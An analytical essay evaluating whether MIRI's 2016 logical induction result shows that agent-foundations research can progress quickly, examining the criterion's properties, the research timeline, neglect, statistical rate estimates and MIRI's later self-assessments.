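The calibration theorem has conditions because a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. For example, a billion consecutive sentences might be all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π, so the right price for each is 50 cents. If ever larger clusters follow, the overall frequency of truth never converges. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average price matches the frequency of truth infinitely often, which is weaker than ordinary calibration.

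Read literally, non-dogmatism forbids ever being certain without proof. Logical inductors can break this rule, since a market could set every price to zero on day 23 and still satisfy the criterion. The rule does hold for limiting prices. Suppose the axioms can't refute φ but its price sinks towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. This would exploit the market, which the criterion rules out, so the price can't sink to zero.

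The same theorem explains why a logical inductor fails to become certain of general laws. For example, the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent means that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic comes to accept this for proofs of any particular length. But if the axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's theorem they can't prove the general claim, so the claim's limiting price stays below $1 and need not even be high. Gaifman's condition would require certainty, but failing to meet it shouldn't count for much against premise 2, because Sawin and Demski had already shown that no computable method could have everything on such a list.

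Logical induction less clearly solves the problem of old evidence. Like Garber's Einstein, a logical inductor can be unsure whether a theory entails an observation and change its probabilities when it finds out. But Garrabrant and colleagues think a full answer would also explain how a reasoner comes up with a new theory, and they admit they have much less to offer there. Their program just tries every efficient way of detecting patterns.

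Their list has four properties that Critch's lacks. Logical inductors have three of them: they learn statistical patterns, their conditional probabilities behave roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and in the limit they predict sequences of observations at least as well as an ideal but uncomputable predictor, up to a constant factor. The fourth is giving sensible answers to questions with impossible premises, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Before the proof was found, a logical inductor would probably have had reasonable beliefs about this. But the probability of the premise goes to zero, so nothing guarantees that the answers stay reasonable. Critch hoped that questions of this kind, called "logical counterfactuals", might be solved next.

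### How good a solution

The best evidence that the criterion is good is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and derived the other ten properties from that. They compare this to the case for ordinary probability theory, where many good properties follow from the requirement to avoid Dutch books.

These ten successes are not independent pieces of evidence, however. If an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the lack of some property, then any logical inductor must have that property, and much of the paper works through examples. The failures fit the same pattern. Nobody can collect on a bet that a true but unprovable law holds, or on a bet about what would follow from a false premise. Bets on sentences also don't penalize a reasoner for being slow or for thinking about the wrong thing. The criterion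 captures only the part of good reasoning that bets can test, though that part is large and earlier writers had failed to define it.

I don't think the list of properties was chosen to suit the result, although nobody had agreed in advance on what would count as a solution. Most of the properties come from other people's work, some of it decades old. Savage stated several formal requirements in 1967 that logical inductors meet, and the philosopher Ellery Eells added others in 1990. "Logical Induction" also lists several properties that its authors say they failed to achieve.

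A more serious limitation is that the criterion doesn't select a single set of probabilities. Infinitely many markets satisfy it, and they can disagree about any given sentence on any given day. The paper opens with the question of how much more confident Yitang Zhang's theorem about the gaps between prime numbers should make us in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Logical induction doesn't answer this, because its theorems concern how a reasoner does over a long sequence of questions. Two markets could react very differently to Zhang's theorem and both satisfy the criterion.

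Premise 2 is therefore true if "solution" means a precise account of how to reason well about logic without being omniscient, with a proof that a program can do it. Nobody had combined so many of the desired properties in one computable method before, and Critch's surprise was reasonable. But the premise is false if "solution" means a method for deciding what to believe about a particular conjecture today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a "partial solution", which seems right.

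## How fast the solution came

Premise 3 is that the solution came quickly once a few people worked on the problem. Checking this requires knowing when they began and how long each stage took. MIRI's announcements give some of the dates, and Garrabrant later wrote down most of the others, partly from memory.

### From a workshop to a theorem

In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász released a draft on a neighbouring problem, how a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that an expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. MIRI announced the draft in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The language still can't define truth, but it can describe the probabilities that a reasoner gives to its sentences,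 and those probabilities can satisfy the condition

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In words, whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, the reasoner is certain that it does. The reasoner can know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness, and giving up exactness is enough to avoid the paradoxes. The proof used a fixed-point theorem, as the proof for logical induction later did. But Yudkowsky (2013) admitted in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof showed only that such probabilities exist and gave no way to compute them.

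Garrabrant, then in Los Angeles, came to the subject separately. By December 2013 he had a proposal for assigning probabilities to sentences, and he described it to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a clever person at a local meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own 2012 prior. They worked on the proposal together but gave it up when they realized that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B.

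In August 2014 the two of them visited MIRI, where their conversation with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano turned to giving a late digit of π a probability of one in ten. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a concrete version of that problem, the Benford test. According to Benford's law, the fraction of numbers that start with 1 in many large collections is about log₁₀ 2, or 30.1%. The first digits of the Ackermann function's huge values should look random to any fast program. An algorithm passes the test if the probability it gives to the nth value starting with 1 converges to log₁₀ 2, and if it does equally well on other sequences that look random in this way.

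Garrabrant's group in Los Angeles failed to pass the test for about six months. Soares and Fallenstein published MIRI's agenda during that time. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that worked, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". He and his co-authors wrote a report on it.

Around May Garrabrant noticed that this algorithm might never settle on a probability even for a single fixed sentence. Demski's prior did settle, and to coherent values, so he had two algorithms with different strengths and set out to find one with both. In July he defined an intermediate goal, later named inductive coherence, and a couple of months afterwards Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior achieved it. In January 2016 Garrabrant passed a harder version of the Benford test using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose.

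The main idea came to Garrabrant in February 2016 while he was walking to work. He saw that both goals were special cases of one condition, an early form of the logical induction criterion, under which no gambler with limited starting wealth can become infinitely rich. One kind of gambler can beat a reasoner who fails the Benford test, and another kind can beat a reasoner whose beliefs are incoherent in the limit. Taylor pointed out that they could require the gamblers' bets to vary continuously with the prices. By the end of that day, she and Garrabrant had shown that there was a market no such gambler could beat, and that this was enough to achieve both goals. The team spent about six more months tidying the theory. According to Garrabrant, the first version already had basically all the properties in the final paper, which MIRI released on 12 September.

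The two intermediate papers were submitted on 18 April 2016, two months after the discovery that superseded them. Three days later, Soares announced them in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) and asked whether a single algorithm could have both properties. His colleagues had in effect already answered this question, but Garrabrant recalls that for much of this period they weren't sure whether to make logical induction public, which may be why Soares didn't mention it. In MIRI's September announcement, *New paper* (2016), Soares wrote that Garrabrant had developed logical induction to solve an open problem "we spoke about six months ago". Most of the roughly five months between the announcements went on writing up the result, though anyone who read only the announcements would think the last step took that long.

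### Choosing a starting date

The length of the whole effort depends heavily on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Time to the core proof (February 2016) | Time to publication (September 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaifman defines coherence, 1964 | About 52 years | About 52 years |
| The draft on beliefs about one's own beliefs, March 2013 | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Garrabrant and Demski visit MIRI, August 2014 | 1 year 6 months | 2 years 1 month |
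| Garrabrant aims for both properties at once, about May 2015 | 9 months | 1 year 4 months |
| MIRI publishes the joint problem, April 2016 | Already solved | 5 months |

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the study of logical uncertainty even further back, to Jacob Bernoulli and to George Boole, who in 1854 wanted to unite logic with probability.

Premise 3 is about speed once people were working on the problem, so the count should begin when somebody first tried to do what logical induction does. August 2014 seems the best starting point. Before then, Garrabrant and Demski were looking for a good prior, and the 2013 draft addressed only one of the properties that logical inductors turned out to have. Starting in May 2015 would make the research look faster than it was, because a large part of it was working out that the two properties were the right ones to combine. Counting from August 2014,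 the solution took about a year and a half to find and two years to publish.

A proponent who contrasts those two years with the fifty before them is comparing work on different problems. Gaifman was defining an ideal, and he couldn't have stated the logical induction criterion anyway, because the theory of efficient computation hardly existed in 1964. Garrabrant and colleagues took their framework from Demski's 2012 paper. They say that their use of prices closely resembles a learning algorithm that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock published, also in 2012, and that they drew some inspiration from Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that computational complexity theory bears on logical uncertainty. Progress after 2013 may have been sudden partly because these ideas had only recently become available.

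No source records how many hours the work took, but the number of authors allows an upper estimate. Seven people wrote the two April papers and the September one. If all seven had worked on nothing else from August 2014 to September 2016, the total would be about fifteen person-years, not counting any unnamed members of the Los Angeles group. The true figure must be much lower, because Garrabrant didn't join MIRI full time until December 2015 and MIRI's small research team had other topics to work on. A guess of four people at half time gives about four person-years, which is probably closer. That is roughly the effort of one doctorate, which is fast for a result that Critch had not expected for at least a decade.

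### Finding the question and proving the theorem

Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the two intermediate papers. In a 2016 exchange with the commenter Gregory Lewis, Soares agreed that the papers were technically unimpressive, in the sense that the results were "pretty easy" to get once someone was looking for them. The team had finished the proof in one of the papers in less than a week.

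*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) considers a forecaster who predicts the results of large computations after seeing the results of small ones. The answers may arrive after any length of delay, so the forecaster can make many predictions before learning whether the early ones were right. In this setting, even the best possible forecaster may have an average regret (its shortfall in accuracy) that never shrinks to zero. The paper avoids this problem by scoring forecasters only on certain sparse, independent subsequences of their predictions. Its algorithm converges to the best possible predictions, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

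The other paper shows how short the proofs could be. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider groups of three sentences, φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ, which an efficient program can write down and of which exactly one is provably true. They require that

Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) → 1 as n → ∞,

and that the probability of a contradiction goes to zero. Now let every φₙ be a theorem and put a contradiction in place of each of the other two sentences. Exactly one of the three is still true, so the total goes to 1. The two contradictions contribute nothing in the limit, so the probability of the theorem must go to 1 on its own. A reasoner who meets the definition therefore learns to trust any efficiently listed sequence of theorems, however long their proofs. The argument takes two lines, and most of the others in that part of the paper are nearly as short. The hard part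 was finding a definition from which so much follows.

Soares described Garrabrant's path to these papers as a series of observations. Garrabrant began with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which fails at tasks that require it to reason about itself, and he judged that this failure was not easy to patch. He then identified two abilities AIXI might lack. One was to respect logical relationships between claims, such as the fact that a program can't output both an odd and an even number. The other was to use frequencies, such as the fact that about a tenth of the digits of π computed so far are 7s. Finally, he saw that the obvious algorithm for either ability rules out the other. Soares thought these observations were the impressive part and that the reviewers had judged the wrong thing, since the difficulty of an insight is much harder to judge afterwards than the difficulty of a proof.

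Soares said he had told Open Philanthropy before the review that he saw only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would find the result on delayed feedback "good" on its own, and a 20% chance for inductive coherence. If so, he did not settle on this view afterwards to defend his organization against a poor review. Lewis replied that the more likely explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong things or not doing much good research. He also said that outsiders can't easily see the value of unusual insights until they lead to good papers or the respect of other researchers. That is a fair general rule, because anyone could claim that the hard part of an easy paper was thinking of it. But in this case, the insight led within months to something outsiders could check.

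Garrabrant's dates support Soares only in part. The final proof took a day once the gambling condition was identified, and the harder Benford test took about a month. But the group was stuck on the original Benford test for about half a year after Garrabrant stated it. Though he admits that its first formulation had ugly features, the group knew roughly what it wanted and couldn't find an algorithm that did it. Soares is right that checking the proofs was quick, but much of the time went into inventing an algorithm or definition that worked, a step between asking a question and proving a theorem.

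In the 2013 work, finding the question and proving the result were harder to separate. Yudkowsky recounts that Christiano arrived at a week-long workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem. The four participants spent the week proving that one version after another either couldn't work or wouldn't help an AI modify itself safely. They used each failure to decide what to change in the next version, and a day after the workshop was due to end, they had one that looked as if it might work. They had a reason to expect success, which was that a rational agent ought to be able to reflect on itself somehow. Yudkowsky thought that without this reason they would have ended up with only impossibility results.

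AI systems can now do some of the proving very fast. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence set a research system to work on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a 2008 question about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. By the startup's account, the system had a complete proof during the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system ran on an unreleased model from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, so neither he nor the startup is neutral. But this conjecture already had a precise statement to prove, and logical uncertainty had none until February 2016. A similar system would have saved Garrabrant and his colleagues a few days on the delayed-feedback proof, and perhaps months on the Benford test. It would have helped less with seeing that two different goals were cases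 of one condition, and only by letting them discard bad formulations faster than the 2013 workshop did by hand. If that kind of insight was the slow step, fast proofs alone won't make the rest of the agenda quick.

### Neglect as an explanation

The problem may have stayed open mainly because so few people tried to solve it. Garrabrant says he was very lucky to meet Demski, who turned out to be almost the only other person attempting the same thing. They met by chance at a local social event, without knowing of each other's work, so this was hardly a problem that a whole profession had tried and failed to solve.

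Muehlhauser (2013), then MIRI's executive director, had already argued in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that such delays are common. He compared research to a financial market in which bargains go unnoticed. One of his examples was the 2013 draft on self-reference, which built on ideas from the 1940s or earlier. Another was I. J. Good's 1959 thesis that intelligent machines would design still better ones. By Muehlhauser's account, no professional philosopher analysed it until 2010. He concluded that, because theorists often gain little personally from such work, people who care about a neglected question shouldn't assume that progress on it will be hard.

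Several readers disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, said that somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he had had in his own research. He usually made progress only when a problem needed several tools that few people in the field knew, and almost nobody knew all of them. Another reader blamed hindsight, since the path to a solution looks short only after someone has found it. A third pointed to Bell's theorem in quantum physics, which needs only first-year college mathematics. Einstein missed it, and it appeared about thirty years after the paper he wrote with two colleagues that prompted it.

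Bell's theorem has an easy proof, yet very able people who cared about the subject missed it, so neglect isn't the only possible reason for a long delay. Steinhardt's point also fits logical induction, which combines betting arguments, complexity theory, fixed points and mathematical logic. Still, neglect explains a good deal of the delay here. Few earlier writers had wanted an algorithm of this kind, and once a small group did, they found one within two years.

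To the extent that neglect explains the success, the success is little evidence about the tractability of problems that many people have already tried to solve. Muehlhauser called decision theory a "glaring exception" to his pattern, because philosophers have given it a great deal of attention and can make their names by advancing it. He reported that a MIRI workshop had nonetheless found plenty of easy progress to make there. But parts of a subject can be easy even if its central problem is very hard, and logical counterfactuals, which Critch hoped would come next, may be such a problem.

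Proponents can reasonably reply that MIRI chose its problems largely because they were neglected. Soares told Lewis that MIRI's topics often look intractable and unimportant from standard points of view. If neglected problems tend to be easier than they look, one should expect more quick successes from MIRI's agenda. Logical induction could also be one of the missing tools for solving the other problems on the agenda. In the September announcement, Soares saw a good chance that it would open new lines of work on questions in decision theory and game theory "that have long seemed intractable".

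This reply works for problems that nobody has seriously attempted, but by 2016 researchers had seriously attempted the rest of the agenda. Soares told Lewis that MIRI had been thinking about its problems for more than a decade. The 2013 workshop was an attempt at one of them, the problem of trusting a successor, and Yudkowsky warned at the time that the draft didn't settle it. MIRI's researchers had also spent years on the other topics, which were still open when they published logical induction.

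## How much one success in several years shows

Premise 4 is that the agenda's other topics are similar enough to logical uncertainty for researchers to repeat the success. Ten years have passed since logical induction, so we can check the premise against what the field has produced. But people who know the field well disagree about which results are comparable to logical induction.

### Candidate successes

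The main candidates, counting from 2013, are:

- Löbian cooperation (2013): Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, and it follows that both programs cooperate. Critch later proved a version for programs with limited resources, which MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists among MIRI's papers.
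- Reflective oracles (2015) and the grain of truth problem (2016): If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither ever finishes. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would be paradoxical. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used one to define agents that can predict each other.
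- Logical induction (2016).
- Infra-Bayesianism (2020): Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) names it as one of the two most interesting pieces of MIRI's public work that year. The other was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world.
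- Finite factored sets (2021): Garrabrant's method for inferring which variables come earlier in time from the way they depend on one another. One commenter counted it among his main contributions in a 2025 online discussion of the essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.
- Natural latents (2023 to 2025): John Wentworth and David Lorell's conditions under which two observers with different models of the world must share a concept. Another commenter in that discussion called it a plausible early step towards a science of intelligence.

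Someone who counts all six gets about one success every two years, but others count fewer. In 2025 a researcher in program induction, the study of how machines infer programs from examples, commented on a new project that drew on agent foundations. The researcher did not think the field had made many significant breakthroughs and could name only two or three: reflective oracles, logical induction and "perhaps" infra-Bayesianism together with Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete models. The researcher put natural latents in a separate category. Someone who requires a result as complete as logical induction might count only one.

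Even the reflective oracle result has a serious gap. Kosoy (2023) points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that many different reflective oracles exist and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. In effect, somebody has to coordinate the agents' designs in advance, which is a strong assumption when the agents may have different makers.

Any count will also tend to miss the newest results, because it takes years to see whether others build on them. Work from 2025 and 2026 may look more important later.

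### The problems still open

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant named fourteen central problems. They include naturalized induction (how an agent learns about a world that contains it), ontological crises (what happens to a goal about diamonds when the agent replaces its theory of matter), corrigibility (whether an agent will let people correct it) and counterfactuals. Logical induction partly answers one of the fourteen, logical uncertainty, and helps with another, Vingean reflection. The remaining candidate successes bear on several of the other problems but have not settled them.

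Logical counterfactuals matter most for this argument, because Critch named them as a possible next success. Suppose a program has to choose between $5 and $10, and will take the $10. To justify the choice, it should compare the $10 with what it would have got by taking the $5. But the program's code determines its choice, so the statement "it takes the $5" is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" comes out true. We want a theory in which that sentence is false, but no such theory is generally accepted.

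Logical induction depends on bets that can eventually be settled. Logical counterfactuals lack this feature, because nobody can settle a bet on what a program would have got from a choice it didn't make.

At least two of Kosoy's open problems have the same difficulty. One concerns "traps", or actions that an agent can't undo. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, one of which leads permanently to a good outcome and the other to a bad one. If it has no information about which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by pressing one. A logical inductor is allowed any finite number of mistakes, but this agent can't recover from even one. The other problem concerns goals about things an agent never observes directly, such as how many people have malaria. What the agent observes doesn't determine what it should count as success.

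Vingean reflection is more like logical uncertainty, because it often becomes clear later whether an agent was right to trust its future beliefs. It is also the topic that logical induction helped with most. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for some of the agenda, but it is weakest for problems where feedback arrives too late or never, including the one Critch most wanted solved.

### Estimating a rate from one event

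Even if the remaining problems were all of the same kind, a single success would tell us little about how often to expect another. Suppose that successes arrive at random around some steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, and let m be the number we should expect in a given period. After seeing exactly one, we can ask which values of m would make that surprising. Seeing even one success has a probability of only 2.5% if

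1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025.

Seeing no more than one has a probability of only 2.5% if

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57.

Dividing these two values by the number of years gives a 95% interval for the yearly rate. The table starts in 2013, when MIRI made agent foundations its main focus. The last column shows how long five more successes would take at the central rate.

| Successes counted | Period | Central rate per year | 95% interval | Five more would take |
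|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years, to 2016 | 0.33 | 0.008 to 1.86 | 15 years |
| One | 13 years, to 2026 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 0.43 | 65 years |
| Three | 13 years, to 2026 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.67 | 22 years |

The intervals matter more than the central rates. With one success in three years, five more could take anywhere from less than three years to almost 600. Anyone who felt sure in 2016, after seeing logical induction, that the field was moving quickly or slowly was relying on something other than the track record.

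The three-year figure is also biased, because the period it covers ends at the moment of success. If you rolled a die until it showed a six, divided one by the number of rolls, and repeated this many times, your answers would average about 36%, though the true chance of a six is about 17%. The short runs pull the average up. An estimate that ends in September 2016 has the same bias, and extending the period to 2026 removes it.

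The row with three successes in thirteen years is probably the fairest, since it matches the upper end of the 2025 researcher's count. But assuming that only five more problems remain is optimistic. If each of the other thirteen problems on MIRI's 2018 list needed its own success, solving them all would take about 56 years at that rate.

### Updating on a quiet decade

These rates leave out what someone believed before seeing any results. We can include that with Bayes' theorem. Take the claim that most of the agenda's problems would yield to a small team within several years, and call it T. Suppose a sceptic starts by giving T a probability of 20%. They think an early success like logical induction had a 90% chance of happening if T is true and a 40% chance if it is false, since even a very hard field may contain one easier problem. After the success, their probability should be

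(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36.

So logical induction nearly doubles their confidence in T, from 20% to 36%, but they should still think T is more likely false than true.

Now suppose that ten years pass without another result as good. The sceptic thinks this had a 10% chance if T is true and a 60% chance if it is false. (In terms of rates, that means one major success every four years or so if T is true and one every twenty years if it isn't.) Their probability becomes

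(0.36 × 0.1) / (0.36 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.6) ≈ 0.09.

They end at about 9%, well below where they started. The decade outweighs the success here because it favours the sceptic by a factor of six, whereas the success favoured T by a factor of only 2.25. All these numbers are invented for illustration, and a proponent could choose different ones.

But the second step assumes that nothing since 2016 has equalled logical induction. If infra-Bayesianism has, then the decade did contain a success of that kind. The sceptic gave this a 90% chance if T is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so their probability of T should rise from 36% to about 56%. Two people can therefore agree about every theorem and every date, use the same likelihoods, and finish at 9% and 56%. Someone who thinks infra-Bayesianism is as likely to count as not should finish at about 32%, close to the 36% they started with.

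Infra-Bayesianism probably isn't yet a success equal to logical induction. It may well apply more widely, since MIRI's 2020 update lists decision theory and the problem of agents inside their own worlds among the topics it might help with. But Kosoy described it that year as opening the way to such problems. In 2023 Kosoy still listed learning when the truth lies outside one's hypotheses, the problem infra-Bayesianism was made for, among the key problems to be solved. Logical induction came with an algorithm that met most of a long-standing list of requirements. By that standard the lower figure is more accurate, though someone who values new frameworks over finished solutions could reasonably disagree.

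### Two selection effects

People chose logical induction as the example after it had succeeded. MIRI's forecasts show that its staff didn't single the topic out beforehand. Soares and later Garrabrant scored each year's progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compared the scores with Soares's predictions, which are in brackets.

| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
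| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

Soares and Fallenstein put two parts of their agenda, error tolerance and value specification, outside highly reliable agent design. Soares expected four of the five topics to make the same modest progress in 2015. Logical uncertainty did much better than that, and error tolerance did much worse. If error tolerance had advanced quickly instead, people who argue that progress can be quick would now cite it as their example, and logical uncertainty would be one of the problems still unsolved.

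If T is false and each of the five topics had a 10% chance of an early success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which could explain a figure like the sceptic's 40%. To get the 90% figure for a world in which T is true, each topic needs a chance of about 37%. If someone had named logical uncertainty in advance, we could compare 37% with 10% for that one topic, and the success would have raised the sceptic's probability of T from 20% to 48%. Since nobody did, it should rise only to 36%.

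The other selection effect is that easier problems get solved first. If people start working on six problems at once, and the problems take 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, one will be solved after two years. Someone who extrapolates from that pace would expect the other five to be solved by year 12. Only two of them will be, even if people keep working just as hard, because the remaining problems take longer.

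*Science is mining not foraging*, an essay on why research gets harder, predicts that questions that are easy to ask but have long gone unanswered will be the hardest to answer. On this view, research is most productive on questions that have only just become possible to work on. Logical uncertainty was arguably such a question in 2014, because some of the ideas behind the solution were only two years old. But the same small community has since worked on the agenda's remaining problems for another decade, so they increasingly look like old questions.

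MIRI's scores only slightly support the hope that logical induction would make the other topics easier. Progress on Vingean reflection rose to 4 in 2016 and stayed there, but decision theory scored 3 before, during and after the year of logical induction. MIRI graded its own work, and each score mostly reflects the best result of that year, so the scores are weak evidence either way. One year is also a short time for a new tool to spread.

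### MIRI's account of its own progress

MIRI was still fairly cheerful in 2018, which its *2018 in Review* (2019) describes as a "great year" when research "continued apace". But its fundraising appeal that year called a list of recent public results in agent foundations "relatively small" compared with two papers in preparation. Outsiders also had less evidence to judge by than before. MIRI had begun new research directions in 2017, and its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reports a decision to keep new results private by default.

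MIRI's 2020 update makes it unlikely that MIRI had an unpublished result equal to logical induction. Soares wrote there that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the project, but he said they had been moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

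The failed project was separate from agent foundations, as the term is normally used. It sought a practical way to build AI that would be easier to align, without the training methods behind today's systems. MIRI's work on agent foundations continued alongside it and produced Cartesian frames in the same year. Duncan Sabien, who has worked for MIRI, makes a similar distinction. He calls the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency, but says a later research push in 2020 and 2021 came to essentially nothing. However, he is praising the team's influence, which is easier to achieve than a solution.

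The private project does weaken the evidence from the quiet decade, because it took up much of MIRI's effort. In 2020, MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, and its largest research effort was not agent foundations. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. One would expect fewer successes from a field whose main sponsor was mostly doing other things.

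By January 2024 MIRI was much more pessimistic. Its update that month conceded that not much progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and in December MIRI (2024) described such work as having gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". By then it was asking governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and pessimism about research strengthens the case for a halt. Still, organizations don't often volunteer that their own main programme fell short, so the admission deserves some weight.

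MIRI's verdict is about progress against a deadline. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI with broadly human abilities. A field can progress at a respectable pace and still be far too slow to finish in that time. The verdict is therefore strong evidence against the conclusion that researchers could finish in time, but weaker evidence about how much they could do with more people or more years.

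### Too few people to judge by

Kosoy, whose agenda seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, said in 2023 that its rate of progress per person-hour had been "pretty good so far" and that it had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time, since most of the work still lay ahead. This was Kosoy's assessment of Kosoy's own agenda, and Kosoy wanted to recruit people to it.

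Commenters on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* had the same argument about the field as a whole. One of them listed logical induction and several other advances, but doubted that ten years of work had achieved a clear tenth of what was needed. This person guessed that the field would have a 25% chance of success if it had a hundred years and could be built up carefully. Another replied that the past decade would look very good for a normal science with no deadline, and estimated that twenty years of spending on technical and governance work added up to less than the €1.2 billion that the physics laboratory CERN costs each year.

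A third commenter thought that slow progress proved little because a very small group had done the best work. In this commenter's view, deep technical problems usually need large groups, a genius of the kind seen a few times in a generation, or both, and a serious attempt would take something like a dozen people of Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update made the same point, guessing that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original lines of attack on alignment. This reader added that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it did for Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Those examples have the selection problem described above, but the argument from small numbers doesn't depend on them.

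The best defence of agent foundations against its own record is that so few people tried. If that is right, a decade without a comparable success was more likely under T than the 10% the sceptic assumed. Suppose it had a 40% chance if T is true and an 80% chance if T is false. The sceptic's probability for T then falls from 36% to 22%, close to where it began, rather than to 9%.

However, this restores the expectation of speed only if more people would mean proportionally more progress. Suppose fifteen people had worked full time for thirteen years and produced three successes, or one per 65 person-years. At the same rate, the 144 researchers at a dozen universities would produce about two a year and solve five more problems in under three years. Kosoy thinks something like this could happen, because the agenda contains many well-defined problems that can be attacked in parallel. But Kosoy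 was answering Soares, who had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more of them to a programme helps very little.

The growth of alignment research so far gives Soares some support. The commenter who doubted the ten-year record estimated that the number of people working on "alignment" had grown about a hundredfold, and thought most of the newcomers had worked on easier problems nearby instead of the central ones. The same could happen to agent foundations if it grew quickly. More researchers might also just discover sooner that a problem has no solution. The third commenter, though the strongest advocate of a larger effort, conceded this, citing Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to put all of mathematics on a formal footing. Even if the whole world had joined in, the commenter argued, it would at best have reached Gödel's proof of the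 limits of such systems a little earlier.

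## What the idealization leaves out

Premise 5 is that solving an idealized problem brings a practical solution closer. Logical induction is a difficult case for it because most of its guarantees are asymptotic. They describe what happens as time goes to infinity and may imply nothing about any given date, whereas someone with an hour to decide whether a program is safe to run needs a sensible probability by then.

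### Guarantees without dates

The logical induction criterion places no limits on a reasoner's prices over any fixed number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A trader can win only a limited amount in a limited time, and the criterion forbids only unlimited winnings. A program that prices every sentence at 50 cents for a trillion days and then switches to a logical inductor's prices is therefore also a logical inductor. Every real computer stops after finitely many days, so nobody could tell from its complete record of prices whether it had been running a logical inductor.

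The algorithm in the paper can't waste a trillion days so freely, because its construction limits how much it can lose to any one trader. The trading firm described earlier gives trader k, with a budget of b dollars, a weight of 1/2^(k+b). It can lose at most $2 on everyone else and never gains more than $1 overall. So if this trader wins G dollars,

G / 2^(k+b) − 2 ≤ 1, which means that G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

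For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2²¹, or about $6.3 million. If this trader gains 10 cents each time the algorithm repeats some mistake, the algorithm could repeat it about 63 million times. Most useful traders would come much later than twentieth. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a trader whose program is only 20 bits long could be about the millionth, and it would not start trading until about day one million. The algorithm might learn much faster than these upper limits imply, but the paper doesn't prove that it does.

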